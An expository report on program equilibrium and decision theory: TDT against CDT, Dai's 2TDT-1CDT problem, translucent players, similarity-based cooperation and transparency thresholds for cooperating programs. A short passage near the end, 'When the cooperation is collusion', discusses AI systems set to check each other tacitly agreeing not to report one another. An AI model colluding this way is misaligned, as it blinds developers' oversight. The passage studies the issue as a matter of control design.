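A TDT agent chooses as though it controlled the logical output of its own computation, as Yudkowsky wrote in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, it therefore estimates how much more likely the other player is to cooperate if that output is "cooperate". In a discussion with Wei Dai, Yudkowsky explicitly rejected the idea that a TDT agent judges other agents by type and cooperates with them because they run TDT.

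Let *p* be the probability that the other player cooperates if the TDT agent does, and *q* the probability that the other player cooperates if the TDT agent defects. With the payoffs used here, cooperating is worth 3*p* − 1 on average and defecting 3*q*. A TDT agent therefore cooperates when *p* − *q* is more than 1/3.

| Opponent | *p* | *q* | TDT agent's move |
|---|---|---|---|
| A TDT agent, when both know what the other is and what it knows | 1 | 0 | Cooperate |
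| FairBot, if it can prove what the TDT agent will do | 1 | 0 | Cooperate |
| CooperateBot | 1 | 1 | Defect |
| DefectBot | 0 | 0 | Defect |
| A TDT agent that wrongly thinks it faces DefectBot | 0 | 0 | Defect |
| A program that cooperates with every TDT agent, whatever it does | 1 | 1 | Defect |

FairBot earns cooperation without running TDT, and the mistaken TDT agent doesn't earn it. If Ben rewards TDT agents simply for being TDT agents, each will defect against his program and leave him with −1. To get their cooperation, his program has to respond to what they do.

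### Telling conduct from procedure

A program that reads another program's code sees the other's decision procedure and can often work out how it will behave, so it could be responding to either. CliqueBot responds to the text of the code, and is unfair by Yudkowsky and Soares's definition. FairBot also reads the code, but only to find out whether the other program provably cooperates.

DupocBot is meant to do the same, but it also defects against cooperative programs whose code is too convoluted for a short proof that they cooperate. Anna could raise her payoff from −1 to 2 by rewriting such a program more clearly, even though DupocBot has no rule about style. A predictor with limited abilities can therefore penalise a procedure without anyone intending it.

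PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot because CooperateBot would cooperate with DefectBot, even though DefectBot isn't in the game. Yudkowsky and Soares regard it as unfair to punish an agent for its behaviour in a different problem. Their example is a mind reader who pays $1,000,000 only to agents that would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. By that standard PrudentBot is unfair to CooperateBot. The standard seems too strict for program games, where looking at how an opponent treats defectors is a natural way to check whether it would tolerate a defection. But if a program may judge an agent by anything the agent would do, then TrollBot, which rewards others for cooperating with DefectBot, is fair too.

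Randomising is also hard to classify. In one version of Oesterheld and Conitzer's example, the seller leaves both boxes empty if she predicts that the buyer will choose by tossing a coin. This looks like a penalty for how the buyer chooses. But Oesterheld and Conitzer argue that the decision to toss a coin should be as predictable as any other. If tossing a coin counts as one of the buyer's options, the seller is responding to what the buyer does.

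We can find out what a program is penalized for by changing one thing at a time and seeing whether the other program's response changes.

1. Keep the program's moves the same and change how it reaches them, for instance by replacing a calculation with a stored list of answers. If the response changes, the penalty depends on the text or the procedure.
2. Keep the label and as much of the text as possible, and change the move. If the response stays the same, the penalty isn't for conduct.

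A penalty for conduct remains when the penalized program's code is rewritten without changing its moves, and disappears once that program makes the move that the other program rewards. FairBot passes both tests as long as it can still find the proof it needs. CliqueBot fails the first test, and a program that only reads labels fails the second.

These tests are harder to apply when the predictor's rule is secret and nobody can edit its subjects. Suppose every Scot has always taken one box and every English player has always taken both. A predictor who looks only at nationality would have the same record as one who forecasts each player's act perfectly. Only a player who broke the pattern could reveal the difference. If a Scot takes both boxes and finds the million in box B, the predictor was probably rewarding him for being Scottish.

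## Whether defectors gain when types are hidden

A TDT agent that can see it is facing DefectBot will defect and lose nothing. If it can't identify its opponent, it has to choose the same move against every kind of opponent it might meet. Dai (2009) built a game around this problem, in reply to Yudkowsky's outline of TDT, and argued that CDT clearly wins it. The game is called 2TDT-1CDT because it has two TDT players and one CDT player.

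### The original game

Omega, the truthful predictor from the earlier examples, runs a game with three players. Two are AI systems that run TDT and can't change their own code. One wants paperclips and the other wants staples, so they have no goal in common. Anna designs the third player, and Omega shows its code to the two TDT agents. Omega then picks two of the three players at random to play a single Prisoner's Dilemma, and neither knows which of the other players it is facing.

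Suppose Anna submits a CDT agent.

1. A TDT agent in the game has an even chance of facing the other TDT agent or Anna's CDT agent.
2. If it cooperates, the other TDT agent does too, but the CDT agent defects. It averages 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0.5.
3. If it defects, so does everyone else, and it gets 0.
4. Both TDT agents therefore cooperate, and Anna's agent gets 3 whenever it plays.

If Anna submits a TDT agent instead, all three cooperate and hers gets 2. She does better with the CDT agent, and would submit it even if she reasoned by TDT herself, since Omega's two agents can't rewrite themselves and so won't copy her switch. Dai took this as proof that TDT isn't reflectively consistent, meaning that a TDT agent would sometimes choose to replace its own decision procedure.

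*Another attempt to explain UDT* put 2TDT-1CDT first in a list of open problems in decision theory, and Dai still considered it open thirteen years later.

### A population with a few defectors

The problem can arise without a designer. In Dai's evolutionary version, a random mutation turns one member of a group of TDT agents into a CDT agent. The agents all know that one of them has mutated, but not which one.

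More generally, suppose the members of a large population play one another in random pairs, and a share *p* of them are CDT agents. Everyone knows *p*, but nobody can tell what a particular opponent is. If the TDT agents cooperate, each of them gets 2 from a TDT opponent and −1 from a CDT opponent, for an average of

2(1 − *p*) − *p* = 2 − 3*p*.

A CDT agent gets 3 from a TDT opponent and 0 from another CDT agent, so it averages 3 − 3*p*. That is always 1 more than a TDT agent averages. As long as *p* is below 2/3, the TDT agents still do better by cooperating than they would if they all defected, which would give them 0.

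If types are visible, TDT agents cooperate only with each other. They average 2(1 − *p*), and CDT agents get 0.

| Share of CDT agents | TDT, types hidden | CDT, types hidden | TDT, types visible | CDT, types visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 1.7 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 0 |
| **50%** | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| **60%** | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| **70%** | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |

When 10% of agents are CDT agents, letting agents see their opponent's type lowers each CDT agent's payoff by 2.7 but raises each TDT agent's by only 0.1. Cooperators therefore have little reason to spend resources on inspecting opponents when defectors are rare, even though inspection would wipe out the defectors' advantage.

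If agents with higher payoffs leave more offspring, the hidden CDT agents will spread until they make up two thirds of the population. The TDT agents then stop cooperating, and everybody gets 0. Until that point the average payoff is 2 − 2*p*, where *p* is the share of CDT agents, so it falls from 2 to about 0.67 before cooperation collapses.

The advantage doesn't work in reverse. A few TDT agents hidden among many CDT agents defect like everyone else and also get 0.

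### Three players with visible types

Visible types protect TDT agents when they play in pairs, but may not in groups of three. In a puzzle from 2011, Omega repeatedly draws three agents from a population, wipes their memories, shows them one another's source code and asks each privately for a move. An agent that defects gets 2 children, while one that cooperates gives 3 children to each of the other two and gets none from its own move. Children inherit their parent's decision theory and replace the parent in the population. Each agent cares only about its own number of children.

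CDT agents always defect here, so they behave like DefectBots. The table shows how many children a TDT agent and a DefectBot would each have with the same two partners.

| The other two players | TDT agent's move | TDT agent's children | DefectBot's children |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two TDT agents** | Cooperate | 6 | 8 |
| **One TDT agent and one DefectBot** | Cooperate | 3 | 2 |
| **Two DefectBots** | Defect | 2 | 2 |

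In a group of two TDT agents and a DefectBot, the TDT agents can see which one is the defector. But neither can withhold children from the DefectBot without also withholding them from the other TDT agent. The TDT agents get 3 each if both cooperate and 2 each if both defect, so they cooperate, and the DefectBot gets 8.

When the population is half TDT agents and half DefectBots, both types average 3.5 children. DefectBots have more children than TDT agents when TDT agents are more common than this, and fewer when they are rarer, so the population settles at equal shares. A population of only TDT agents would average 6 children. If defecting instead gives an agent 200 children and cooperating gives each of the others 201, the population settles at 100 DefectBots for every TDT agent.

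In this world, a three-player CliqueBot cooperates only if both other players are CliqueBots, and from any starting mix of the three types, CliqueBots eventually take over. TDT agents lose even though the rules seem perfectly fair to them, which is puzzling.

The rules give each agent the goal of having as many children as possible, but its score is its type's share of the population. Suppose TDT agents start at half the population and each agent plays once per generation. If they refused to cooperate whenever a DefectBot was present, they would average 3 children in the first generation instead of 3.5, so refusing would be a mistake given their goal. But the DefectBots' average would fall from 3.5 to 2, and the TDT share would rise to 60%.

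Refusing to support DefectBots is also better for an agent that cares about later descendants. In a large population, each original TDT agent would have about 42 descendants after three generations if TDT agents refused and 43 if they didn't. After four generations, it would have about 203 if they refused and 150 if they didn't. TDT agents that look this far ahead would refuse, so the puzzle shows no error in how TDT pursues the goal it is given.

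### Deterring the creation of CDT agents

In Dai's original game, the TDT agents read Anna's code before they play, so they could adopt a policy of defecting against everyone if she submits a CDT agent. If Anna knows this, she expects 0 from a CDT agent and 2 from a TDT agent, so she submits the TDT agent.

If the policy fails to deter Anna from submitting a CDT agent, the TDT agents get 0 instead of 0.5. Suppose she would certainly submit one without the threat, and the threat changes her mind with probability *q*. The TDT agents then average 2*q*, so the threat is worth making if *q* is above 1/4. In a population that would otherwise be 10% CDT agents, the TDT agents would give up 1.7 by making the threat, so it would need to keep all the CDT agents out with a probability above 85%.

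Anna could also decide to submit a CDT agent whatever the TDT agents threaten, hoping they will settle for 0.5 once they see it. Dai replied that the game therefore has at least two equilibria, and that someone needs to explain how the agents would select one.

A threat can't deter anyone if the CDT agent is a mutant, because nobody chose to create it. So *q* is 0, and the TDT agents would lose 1.7 per game without preventing any mutations. If everyone defected, the mutants would stop spreading, because every agent would get 0 and no type would have more offspring than another. That would make sense for agents that care about the future make-up of the population, but it isn't deterrence, and the agents in the evolutionary version may not care about that.

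### Whether the gain is due to CDT

A DefectBot hidden among TDT agents gets the same payoff as a CDT agent, although it doesn't reason about anything. A TDT agent that defected because of a malfunction would get that payoff too. It is therefore doubtful that the hidden defector's gain is evidence of good reasoning.

*99LDT x 1CDT oneshot PD tournament as arguable counterexample* (Yudkowsky 2016) describes a tournament in which one CDT agent plays 99 LDT agents. LDT, or logical decision theory, is Yudkowsky's name for the family that includes TDT, UDT and FDT. With the payoffs used here, the CDT agent earns 99 × 3 = 297, and each LDT agent earns 98 × 2 − 1 = 195. Yudkowsky suggests giving both types the same opponents by putting each in turn against 98 LDT agents. The CDT agent then earns 294 and the LDT agent 196.

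He then imagines a slightly different program, LDT-Prime, that doesn't see its choices as matching those of the other LDT agents. It would also defect and earn 294, but unlike a CDT agent it would still take only box B in Newcomb's problem. If this is right, an agent can gain from defecting without having CDT's weaknesses.

But if a slight difference in code separates LDT-Prime from the others, LDT agents would cooperate only with near-identical copies, much as CliqueBots do. If it doesn't, LDT-Prime cooperates like everyone else. The argument therefore depends on a theory of when two programs' choices are linked, and nobody has worked out a general one.

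#### UDT agents with a CDT label

In a related argument, the whole population runs UDT, but 10% of its members have a CDT label that only they can see. If all members of a group with share *s* cooperate, each loses 1 by cooperating and gains 3 whenever its opponent is from the same group, so cooperation is worth 3*s* − 1 on average to each member, provided the other group's choice doesn't change. This is 1.7 for the unlabelled 90%, so they cooperate. It is −0.7 for the labelled 10%, so they defect and get 2.7, the same as real CDT agents.

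On this view, any small group gains if its members choose alike and others can't identify them. The larger group does worse because each of its members has to consider what so many others will do.

The argument explains the gain of a *small* group well, but labelled UDT agents stop behaving like CDT agents once they make up more than a third of the population. At that point 3*s* − 1 becomes positive and they start cooperating, so both groups cooperate and everyone gets 2. CDT agents keep defecting however common they become, which is how they bring the whole population down to 0.

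It is also unclear whether UDT agents would use the label in this way. An agent that chose its policy before learning whether it had a label would average 2 by cooperating regardless of the label, and 0.9 × 1.7 + 0.1 × 2.7 = 1.8 by defecting only when labelled. It would therefore choose to cooperate, and would still cooperate after finding the label. The labelled agents defect only if they take their label as given from the start. A CDT agent would defect without a label, and without knowing how common its type is, because defecting is the dominant move.

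#### Being mistaken for a cooperator

A commenter on *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (Dai, 2023) sees 2TDT-1CDT as an example of a more general rule that an agent always has an advantage if others think their choices are correlated with its own and it knows they aren't. The commenter compares this to knowing you can cheat when everyone else thinks cheating is impossible.

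This seems mostly right, but nobody in the population version has a false belief. At *p* = 0.1, a TDT agent correctly believes that its opponent has a 90% chance of choosing as it does. It cooperates with the CDT agents because it can't tell them from the rest. The CDT agents don't have to deceive anyone to benefit, because the population is cooperative on average.

### Why a CDT agent wouldn't convert

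Dai argues that a CDT agent among TDT agents has no reason to become more like them, and apparently a good reason not to. At *p* = 0.1, a single agent that switched from CDT to TDT would drop from 2.7 to 1.7. Dai doesn't claim that this shows CDT to be right, but it is a fairly natural situation where an agent wouldn't want to adopt UDT, which its supporters had presented as a clear advance that any agent would want.

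The other replies don't remove this difficulty. Even if any small hidden group would gain in the same way, the CDT agent would still lose its gain by converting.

By their own reasoning, the TDT agents have no reason to convert either. If one of them decided to become a CDT agent, the others would decide the same for the same reasons, and all of them would get 0 instead of 1.7. Anna's position in the original game is different because her choice of program doesn't lead Omega's two agents to change theirs.

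Vanessa Kosoy, who studies decision theory through models of learning, answered Dai with a theory of agents that haggle. Each agent first demands the best payoff it could get, then gradually lowers its demand. Once some group of agents can guarantee all its members' demands, those members fix their strategies and the rest keep haggling.

In the three-player game, identical agents of this kind all cooperate. If two of them lower their demands at the same pace and the third is much slower, the two may cooperate while the third defects. If all three lower their demands at very different speeds, all three may defect. Kosoy first claimed that such agents always reach an efficient outcome, one where nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse. She withdrew the claim while working out this example.

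Under her theory, a CDT agent could convert by becoming a slow haggler. It would continue to defect against two faster ones and be no worse off than before. This avoids Dai's objection, but someone still gains by defecting, and the theory doesn't specify which speed designers should choose. Kosoy thinks that no single choice can be best in every situation. Dai found her account of the game plausible if the mathematics works out, but still considered most of his open problems far from solved.

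### Doing well and spreading

Much of the disagreement comes from using "doing better" in two senses. An agent does well by its own aims if it gets the highest payoff its choice could bring about, and it does well at spreading if it gets a higher payoff than its rivals.

Judged by its own aims, a TDT agent in the 10% population is right to cooperate. It gets 1.7 if it cooperates and 0 if it defects, because the other TDT agents would defect too. For this reason, Jaime Sevilla Molina, who commented on Yudkowsky's tournament, couldn't see how LDT was losing. He added that if the prize went only to players who scored higher than the CDT agent, no fixed choice by the LDT agents could win it. With the payoffs used here, they score lower than the CDT agent if they cooperate and tie with it at 0 if they defect.

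If success is measured by spreading, hidden CDT agents do better than TDT agents until they have ruined cooperation for everyone. TDT agents that cared about spreading could also defect to keep their share of the population from shrinking, but each would give up 1.7 now. Having that choice isn't a defect in their theory.

But this distinction doesn't fully answer Dai, because his CDT agent also does well by its own aims. It would earn less if it converted to LDT, even if reproductive success is ignored. Yudkowsky answers that the tournament isn't fair to an LDT agent, since its opponents would all mirror its defection but not a CDT agent's. But he concedes that the situation looks natural, and that such cases refute the general claim that LDT does best on a strictly wider range of fair problems than CDT.

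To settle the dispute, the sides would first have to specify where the types come from. Deterrence might work if designers choose the types and the TDT agents can see what was chosen, but it can't work if types arise by mutation. The sides would also have to agree on whether to judge a theory by what an agent gets from following it or by what the agent would get if it alone switched to another theory. At *p* = 0.1, the first method compares a TDT agent's 1.7 with 0, and the second compares it with 2.7.

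*UDT as a Nash Equilibrium* argues that if all the players in a game have the same utility function, everyone using UDT is an equilibrium and gives everyone the highest expected utility possible. An agent in such a game can adopt UDT without first checking that the others have. The argument doesn't cover the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the players value the same outcome differently, and a comparable mathematical result for that game is still missing. Such a result would have to include a rule for when two differently written programs count as making the same choice, and show what a lone CDT agent could gain by adopting UDT.

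## How much of the other program must be visible

So far, each program has read either all of the other's code or none of it. Most real cases fall in between. A company may publish its bylaws but not its board minutes, and someone who can question an AI model may be unable to see its inner workings.

With the payoffs used here, Anna gains 1 by defecting and loses 3 if Ben defects. In most of these cases, if she raises her chance of defecting, she loses on balance when Ben's chance of cooperating falls by more than a third of that increase. Ben's program therefore needs only enough information about hers to respond that strongly.

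Each agent has to respond to the other. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) points out that in the Prisoner's Dilemma, no one-sided commitment leads to mutual cooperation. If Anna visibly commits to cooperating, Ben's best reply is to defect.

### Plans that may leak

Halpern and Pass (2013), in *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, study players who are partly readable. In their example, two large firms each decide whether to sue the other. Suing brings a small reward, and being sued costs much more. Each board discusses its decision in private, but the decision may leak, and a firm that learns it is about to be sued will sue too.

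If the reward is 1 and the penalty is 3, this game is the report's Prisoner's Dilemma with 2 subtracted from every payoff. A firm that expects the other to cooperate does better by cooperating too if the probability that its plans leak is above 1/3. Halpern and Pass remark that two countries might therefore both gain from spying on each other.

Leaks are awkward to model step by step, because Ben's reaction to Anna's plan could leak as well, and so could her reaction to his. Halpern and Pass avoid this by asking what each player believes the final outcome would be if that player switched plans. Each player needs only a belief about how the others would react, so nobody has to publish a program or a rule for responding to others.

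Halpern and Pass show that if players may hold any such belief, rational players can be expected to avoid a strategy only if its best possible result is worse than the worst possible result of some other strategy. This test rules out very little, even when it is applied repeatedly to the remaining strategies. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating can yield 2 and defecting can yield 0, so cooperation survives the test. Defection also survives, so rational translucent players may do either.

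*Translucent Players* (Capraro and Halpern, 2016) gets more definite predictions by specifying the players' beliefs. Suppose Anna intends to cooperate and thinks Ben will cooperate with probability β. She also thinks that if she changed her plan, there is a probability α that he would notice and defect.

- If she cooperates, she averages 3β − 1.
- If she defects, she averages 3(1 − α)β.

Cooperating is better if αβ is above 1/3. At β = 0.8, α has to be above about 0.42. If she thinks Ben is less than one-third likely to cooperate, cooperating isn't better for her even if detection is certain.

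A TDT agent uses the same threshold, since αβ is the amount by which Ben's chance of cooperating falls if Anna defects. But a leak is an ordinary causal link, so a CDT agent would also cooperate here.

Capraro and Halpern want to explain why people cooperate in laboratory experiments, even with strangers they will never meet. They cite a study in which 90% of people defected when they knew the other player's choice, but only 63% defected when they didn't know it. Translucency fits this result, because a leaked plan to defect can't change a choice the other player is already known to have made.

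The players in most such experiments are anonymous and sit at computers, so their intentions can't leak. Capraro and Halpern suggest that people carry over beliefs from everyday life, where others often can read their intentions, and cite evidence that liars overestimate how easily others can detect their lies. This explanation is plausible, but they hadn't measured α. They also acknowledge that a rival theory, in which people care about total welfare and about whoever is worst off, explains all the same patterns in the games they study.

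Critch and colleagues object that the results on translucency assume common knowledge that everyone is rational, an assumption that may be unrealistic for today's software and institutions. The objection applies to the equilibrium results more than to Anna's calculation above, which depends only on her own beliefs.

### Seeing only how similar two programs are

In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) let each program learn only a single number about its opponent, which measures how different the two programs are. A trusted mediator might supply this number, or the programs might learn that their designers used the same code base. One practical reason for this approach is that a neural network that reads another network's full contents needs an input at least as large as itself, and most successful networks are far larger than their inputs.

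In their simplest example, each designer chooses only a threshold. The program cooperates if the difference it observes is at or below the threshold, and defects otherwise. The observed difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise, drawn separately for each program and uniformly between 0 and 1. For one choice of payoffs, their game is this report's Prisoner's Dilemma with 1 added to every payoff.

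Suppose both designers choose a threshold of 1. The gap is 0 and the noise never exceeds 1, so both programs always cooperate. Now suppose Anna lowers her threshold to 0.9.

1. The gap between the thresholds is now 0.1, so both programs observe larger differences.
2. Anna's program cooperates only if its noise is at most 0.8, so it defects 20% of the time.
3. Ben's program cooperates if its noise is at most 0.9, so it defects 10% of the time.
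4. Anna gains 0.2 from her own defections and loses 0.3 from Ben's. Her average payoff falls from 2 to 1.9.

When Anna's program cooperates less, Ben's reduces its own cooperation by half as much, which is more than the one third needed to deter her. Withdrawing more cooperation doesn't help her either. At a threshold of 0.5, her program always defects and his still cooperates half the time, so her payoff is 1.5.

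Any pair of equal thresholds above 0 and up to 1 is therefore an equilibrium, including two thresholds of 1. For instance, if both designers choose 0.3, each program cooperates 30% of the time and neither designer gains by changing. Two thresholds at or below 0 are also an equilibrium, in which both programs always defect.

The equilibria also depend on the shape of the noise. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues show that when cooperating gives the other player 2 instead of 3 and the noise has a single peak, the equilibria are exactly the pairs of equal thresholds at or below that peak. If the noise is bell-shaped, each program cooperates at most half the time in these equilibria.

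#### What a single number can achieve

With the right measure of difference, this setting supports the same range of outcomes as fully readable code. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues prove a folk theorem for it using a measure that is 0 if both designers submit the agreed programs and 1 otherwise. Each agreed program punishes the other player when it receives a 1.

The programs themselves need very little information, but whoever produces the number still has to inspect both programs closely enough to notice any change, and then report the result honestly.

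The two-valued measure can support very unequal outcomes, just as Tennenholtz's programs can. More natural measures rule these out. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues assume that the measure treats both players alike, that an exact copy of a program counts as at least as similar to it as any other program does, and that a large difference reveals little about the other program's move. Under these assumptions, in games like this Prisoner's Dilemma, both players get the same payoff in any equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on. Roughly, if Anna earned less than Ben, she could do better by submitting a copy of his program. Designers would therefore have less to argue about than with CliqueBot, whose agreed text can favour one side.

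*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) builds similarity into the players' reasoning instead. A player who considers switching strategies treats this as evidence that similar players will switch too. At a similarity of 0, the equilibria are the ordinary Nash equilibria. At a similarity of 1, exact copies must play whichever shared strategy is best for them all. In some games, full cooperation is the only equilibrium when similarity is above 1/2 or 2/3. A causal decision theorist would reject this reasoning, but designers who choose thresholds don't need it, because each threshold causally affects the number that the other program receives.

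#### Training neural networks to use the signal

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues also tested whether neural networks could learn to cooperate in this way. They made the moves more complicated, so that a network couldn't find cooperation by luck. Each network's move was a mathematical function, which counted as more cooperative the closer it was to one target function and the further it was from another. Mutual cooperation gave each network −1, and mutual defection gave each −5. The two networks took turns adjusting to do as well as possible against each other.

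This led to mutual defection when the networks started out random. The average payoff over 26 runs was −5.26, and in every run at least one player ended below −5. If Ben's network doesn't already respond to similarity, Anna's does best by defecting, so neither gains by starting to cooperate.

In another 28 runs, the researchers first trained each network separately to do well against copies of itself and against random networks. Each network learned to cooperate when the observed difference was small and to defect as it grew. When the networks then trained against each other, 26 of the 28 pairs settled into partial cooperation. The average payoff over all 28 runs was −2.77, a little more than halfway from mutual defection to full cooperation. The two players' payoffs differed by about 0.04 on average.

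The networks cooperated almost fully at the end of the first stage of training, then lost part of that cooperation while training against each other. The experiment shows that this kind of cooperation can survive when each network is trained to maximize its own reward, but not that the networks would learn it without the first stage.

### Acting on a belief about the other program

Duclaux and colleagues give each program more than a similarity score. Designers choose from a fixed list of programs, and each program receives a *belief*, which assigns a probability to every program the opponent might be. The belief depends on the opponent's program but may not identify it. If it does identify it, the opponent's code is in effect fully readable. If every possible opponent produces the same belief, the belief gives no information about which one the program faces.

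An ordinary program such as DupocBot, which defects unless it can prove that the other cooperates, needs a rule for acting on a belief about which opponent it faces. Duclaux and colleagues have it consider each possible opponent in turn and add up the probabilities of those it would cooperate with. It cooperates if the total is at least a threshold called its *caution*.

Suppose Ben submits this version of DupocBot with a caution of 0.8, and it is told that Anna's program is DupocBot with probability 50%, CooperateBot with probability 35% and DefectBot with probability 15%. It would cooperate with either of the first two, and their combined probability of 85% is above 0.8, so it cooperates. If Anna's program is DefectBot, Ben gets −1, which could never happen when DupocBot read the full code.

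### When more information changes nothing

Information about a program is useful only if it is connected to the program's move. Duclaux and colleagues formalize this with *undetectable deviations*. A player has undetectable deviations if, for any program they submit and any belief it receives, they could replace that program with one that makes any move they like and looks exactly the same to the other side.

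Their theorem is that if both players have undetectable deviations, the stable outcomes are exactly those of the ordinary game. (It covers designers who each pick a single program and don't randomise between several.) The argument is short:

1. Suppose Anna's and Ben's programs form an equilibrium. Take the move that would be Anna's best reply to the move Ben's program makes.
2. Anna has another program that makes this move and that Ben's program can't distinguish from her present one.
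3. If she switches to it, Ben's program receives the same belief as before and makes the same move.
4. She would therefore get the payoff of her best reply. Since she can't gain by switching, her present move must already be a best reply.
5. The same applies to Ben, so the two moves are a Nash equilibrium of the ordinary game.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual defection is the only equilibrium left. Conversely, every ordinary equilibrium in which neither player randomises survives, because the designers can submit programs that make those moves whatever input they receive.

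The theorem shows that the usefulness of information does not depend on its amount. Ben's program could be given the author of Anna's program, its length and all but one line of its code, but this would be useless if the missing line could make her either cooperate or defect. A label that any program can carry would also be useless. In the folk theorem for similarity, a single bit was enough because it changed whenever Anna submitted a different program.

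If Anna has no undetectable deviations, cooperation may be possible, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. Duclaux and colleagues also leave open whether better information always expands the range of stable outcomes. Better information lets programs catch more deviations, but it also changes their inputs and therefore what they do.

### Eight programs at different levels of transparency

Duclaux and colleagues tested the effect of transparency on eight programs, using the same payoffs as here. Four are the familiar CooperateBot, DefectBot, DupocBot and CupodBot. The other four decide by running their opponent against simple test programs:

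- TitForTatBot runs its opponent against CooperateBot and copies the move.
- DBot runs its opponent against DefectBot and does the opposite.
- OBot cooperates only with programs that cooperate with both CooperateBot and DefectBot.
- EBot defects against any program that cooperates with DefectBot. It cooperates with the rest if they cooperate with CooperateBot or with a program that mirrors its opponent.

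When the code is fully readable, the equilibria fall into three groups. Some equilibria are mixtures, in which each designer picks a program at random with fixed probabilities.

| Group | Chance of mutual cooperation | Average payoff | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Full cooperation** | 100% | 2 | Both submit DupocBot |
| **Partial cooperation** | 61% | 1.5 | Both pick CooperateBot (1/2), OBot (1/3) or EBot (1/6) |
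| **Mutual defection** | 0% | 0 | Both submit DefectBot |

In every fully cooperative equilibrium, each designer picks DupocBot with probability at least 1/9, and no other program appears in all of them. CooperateBot can be a large part of the mixture, but the mixture must also include programs that defect against DefectBot. If two thirds of opponents are CooperateBots and the rest defect against DefectBot, DefectBot earns 3 × 2/3 = 2, which only matches the cooperators' payoff. TitForTatBot can provide some of this protection against DefectBot, but OBot exploits TitForTatBot, whereas it earns nothing against DupocBot.

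Duclaux and colleagues simulated evolution to find out which equilibrium a population would reach. In the simulation, programs that earned more than average became more common. They started from 1,000 random mixtures of the eight programs, and every run ended in full cooperation. DupocBot survived in all of them, with a final share between 15% and 100%. In 955 runs, it coexisted with both CooperateBot and TitForTatBot.

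#### The jump to cooperation

Duclaux and colleagues varied transparency by blurring the beliefs so that similar programs became harder to tell apart. In one version, programs count as similar if they make the same moves against most opponents (*behavioural* signals), and in the other, if their source code has a similar structure (*syntactic* signals). The transparency level is the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes on average, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

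With behavioural signals and a caution of 0.8, every equilibrium at level 0.47 is mutual defection. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appears and every simulated population reaches it. The uncertainty remaining at 0.48 is about that of a guess among three equally likely programs.

The table shows the lowest level tested at which full cooperation is an equilibrium.

| Caution | Behavioural signals | Syntactic signals |
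|---|---|---|
| **0.5** | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| **0.6** | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| **0.7** | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| **0.8** | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| **0.9** | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| **1** | 1 | 1 |

More cautious programs need better information. Syntactic signals permit cooperation at lower levels of transparency than behavioural signals when caution is 0.7 or less, but the reverse is true at 0.8 and 0.9. A program with a caution of 1 cooperates only if it is certain, which is impossible without full transparency because the beliefs are built to leave some probability on DefectBot.

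Below these thresholds, populations almost always end in mutual defection. There are three narrow exceptions with behavioural signals. In one, at levels 0.13 to 0.15 and a caution of 0.8, the population cycles endlessly among four programs and mutual cooperation averages about 20%.

#### How far the results extend

Eight programs are a very small sample of those designers could write. Duclaux and colleagues tried three other lists, of seven, ten and twelve programs, with fully readable code. All populations reached full cooperation with the lists of seven and twelve, and 97.5% did with the list of ten. The list of ten includes a program that defects against DupocBot and cooperates with every other program. This program helps DefectBot and makes it harder for DupocBot to spread.

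Two pairings among the original eight also depend on the unsolved question about proof lengths. The results above assume that the proofs don't fit within DupocBot's limit. If they do fit, 95.9% of populations reach full cooperation when code is fully readable, and there is no longer a single threshold under partial transparency. At higher levels of caution, cooperation is then possible over some low ranges of transparency, stops being possible as transparency rises, and becomes possible again as it rises further.

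The exact thresholds therefore probably mean little outside this set of programs. A sudden jump is also to be expected when each program switches from defecting to cooperating at a fixed number and all the programs are equally cautious. Every program can also assume that its opponent is one of eight, so it never has to allow for an unforeseen one. The general pattern, that more cautious programs need more information to cooperate, seems more likely to hold elsewhere.

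### When the cooperation is collusion

Cooperation that is good for the players may be bad for others. Duclaux and colleagues are mainly interested in AI systems whose developers ask them to check or challenge each other. If each system would gain by reporting the other, but both would be better off if neither did, the systems face a Prisoner's Dilemma. If they cooperate, neither reports the other and the developers learn nothing.

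A developer in this position would want to keep transparency below the threshold by limiting what the systems can find out about each other. The results suggest that this could work, but they don't provide a safe level for real systems. Duclaux and colleagues say that much remains to be done to get from these toy programs to large neural networks.

### Revealing private information on conditions

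Even when both programs are fully readable, their designers may know things that the code doesn't show. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton, 2023) studies programs that can reveal such information only if the other program meets certain conditions.

Suppose Anna and Ben dispute $10. If they fight, each pays $1 and the winner takes the $10. Anna knows whether she is strong, with an 80% chance of winning, or weak, with a 20% chance. Ben thinks the two are equally likely. On average, Anna gains $7 from fighting if she is strong and $1 if she is weak.

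Ben can offer Anna $7, which she would accept whether she is weak or strong, and keep $3. If he offers $1 instead, a weak Anna accepts and he keeps $9, while a strong Anna fights and he averages $1. The lower offer earns him $5 on average, so he makes it. Half the time they fight, which wastes $2.

A strong Anna could prove her strength, but she has little reason to. If she did, Ben would need to offer only $7, which is no more than she expects from fighting, and the proof might reveal something he could use against her.

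If Ben's program is readable, Anna's can be written to reveal her strength only if his will then offer her 50 cents more than she would get by fighting. Anna then gets $7.50 if she is strong and $1.50 if she is weak, Ben averages $5.50, and they never fight. If Ben's program doesn't meet the condition, hers reveals nothing and he is back to $5. If his meets the condition but hers still withholds the information, his offers $1, and she does no better than before. Ben's program must be able to verify the evidence of her strength, since otherwise a weak Anna would claim to be strong.

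DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a folk theorem for such programs. Under certain conditions, the programs can reach outcomes that nobody could improve for one player without making another worse off, even knowing all the players' private information.

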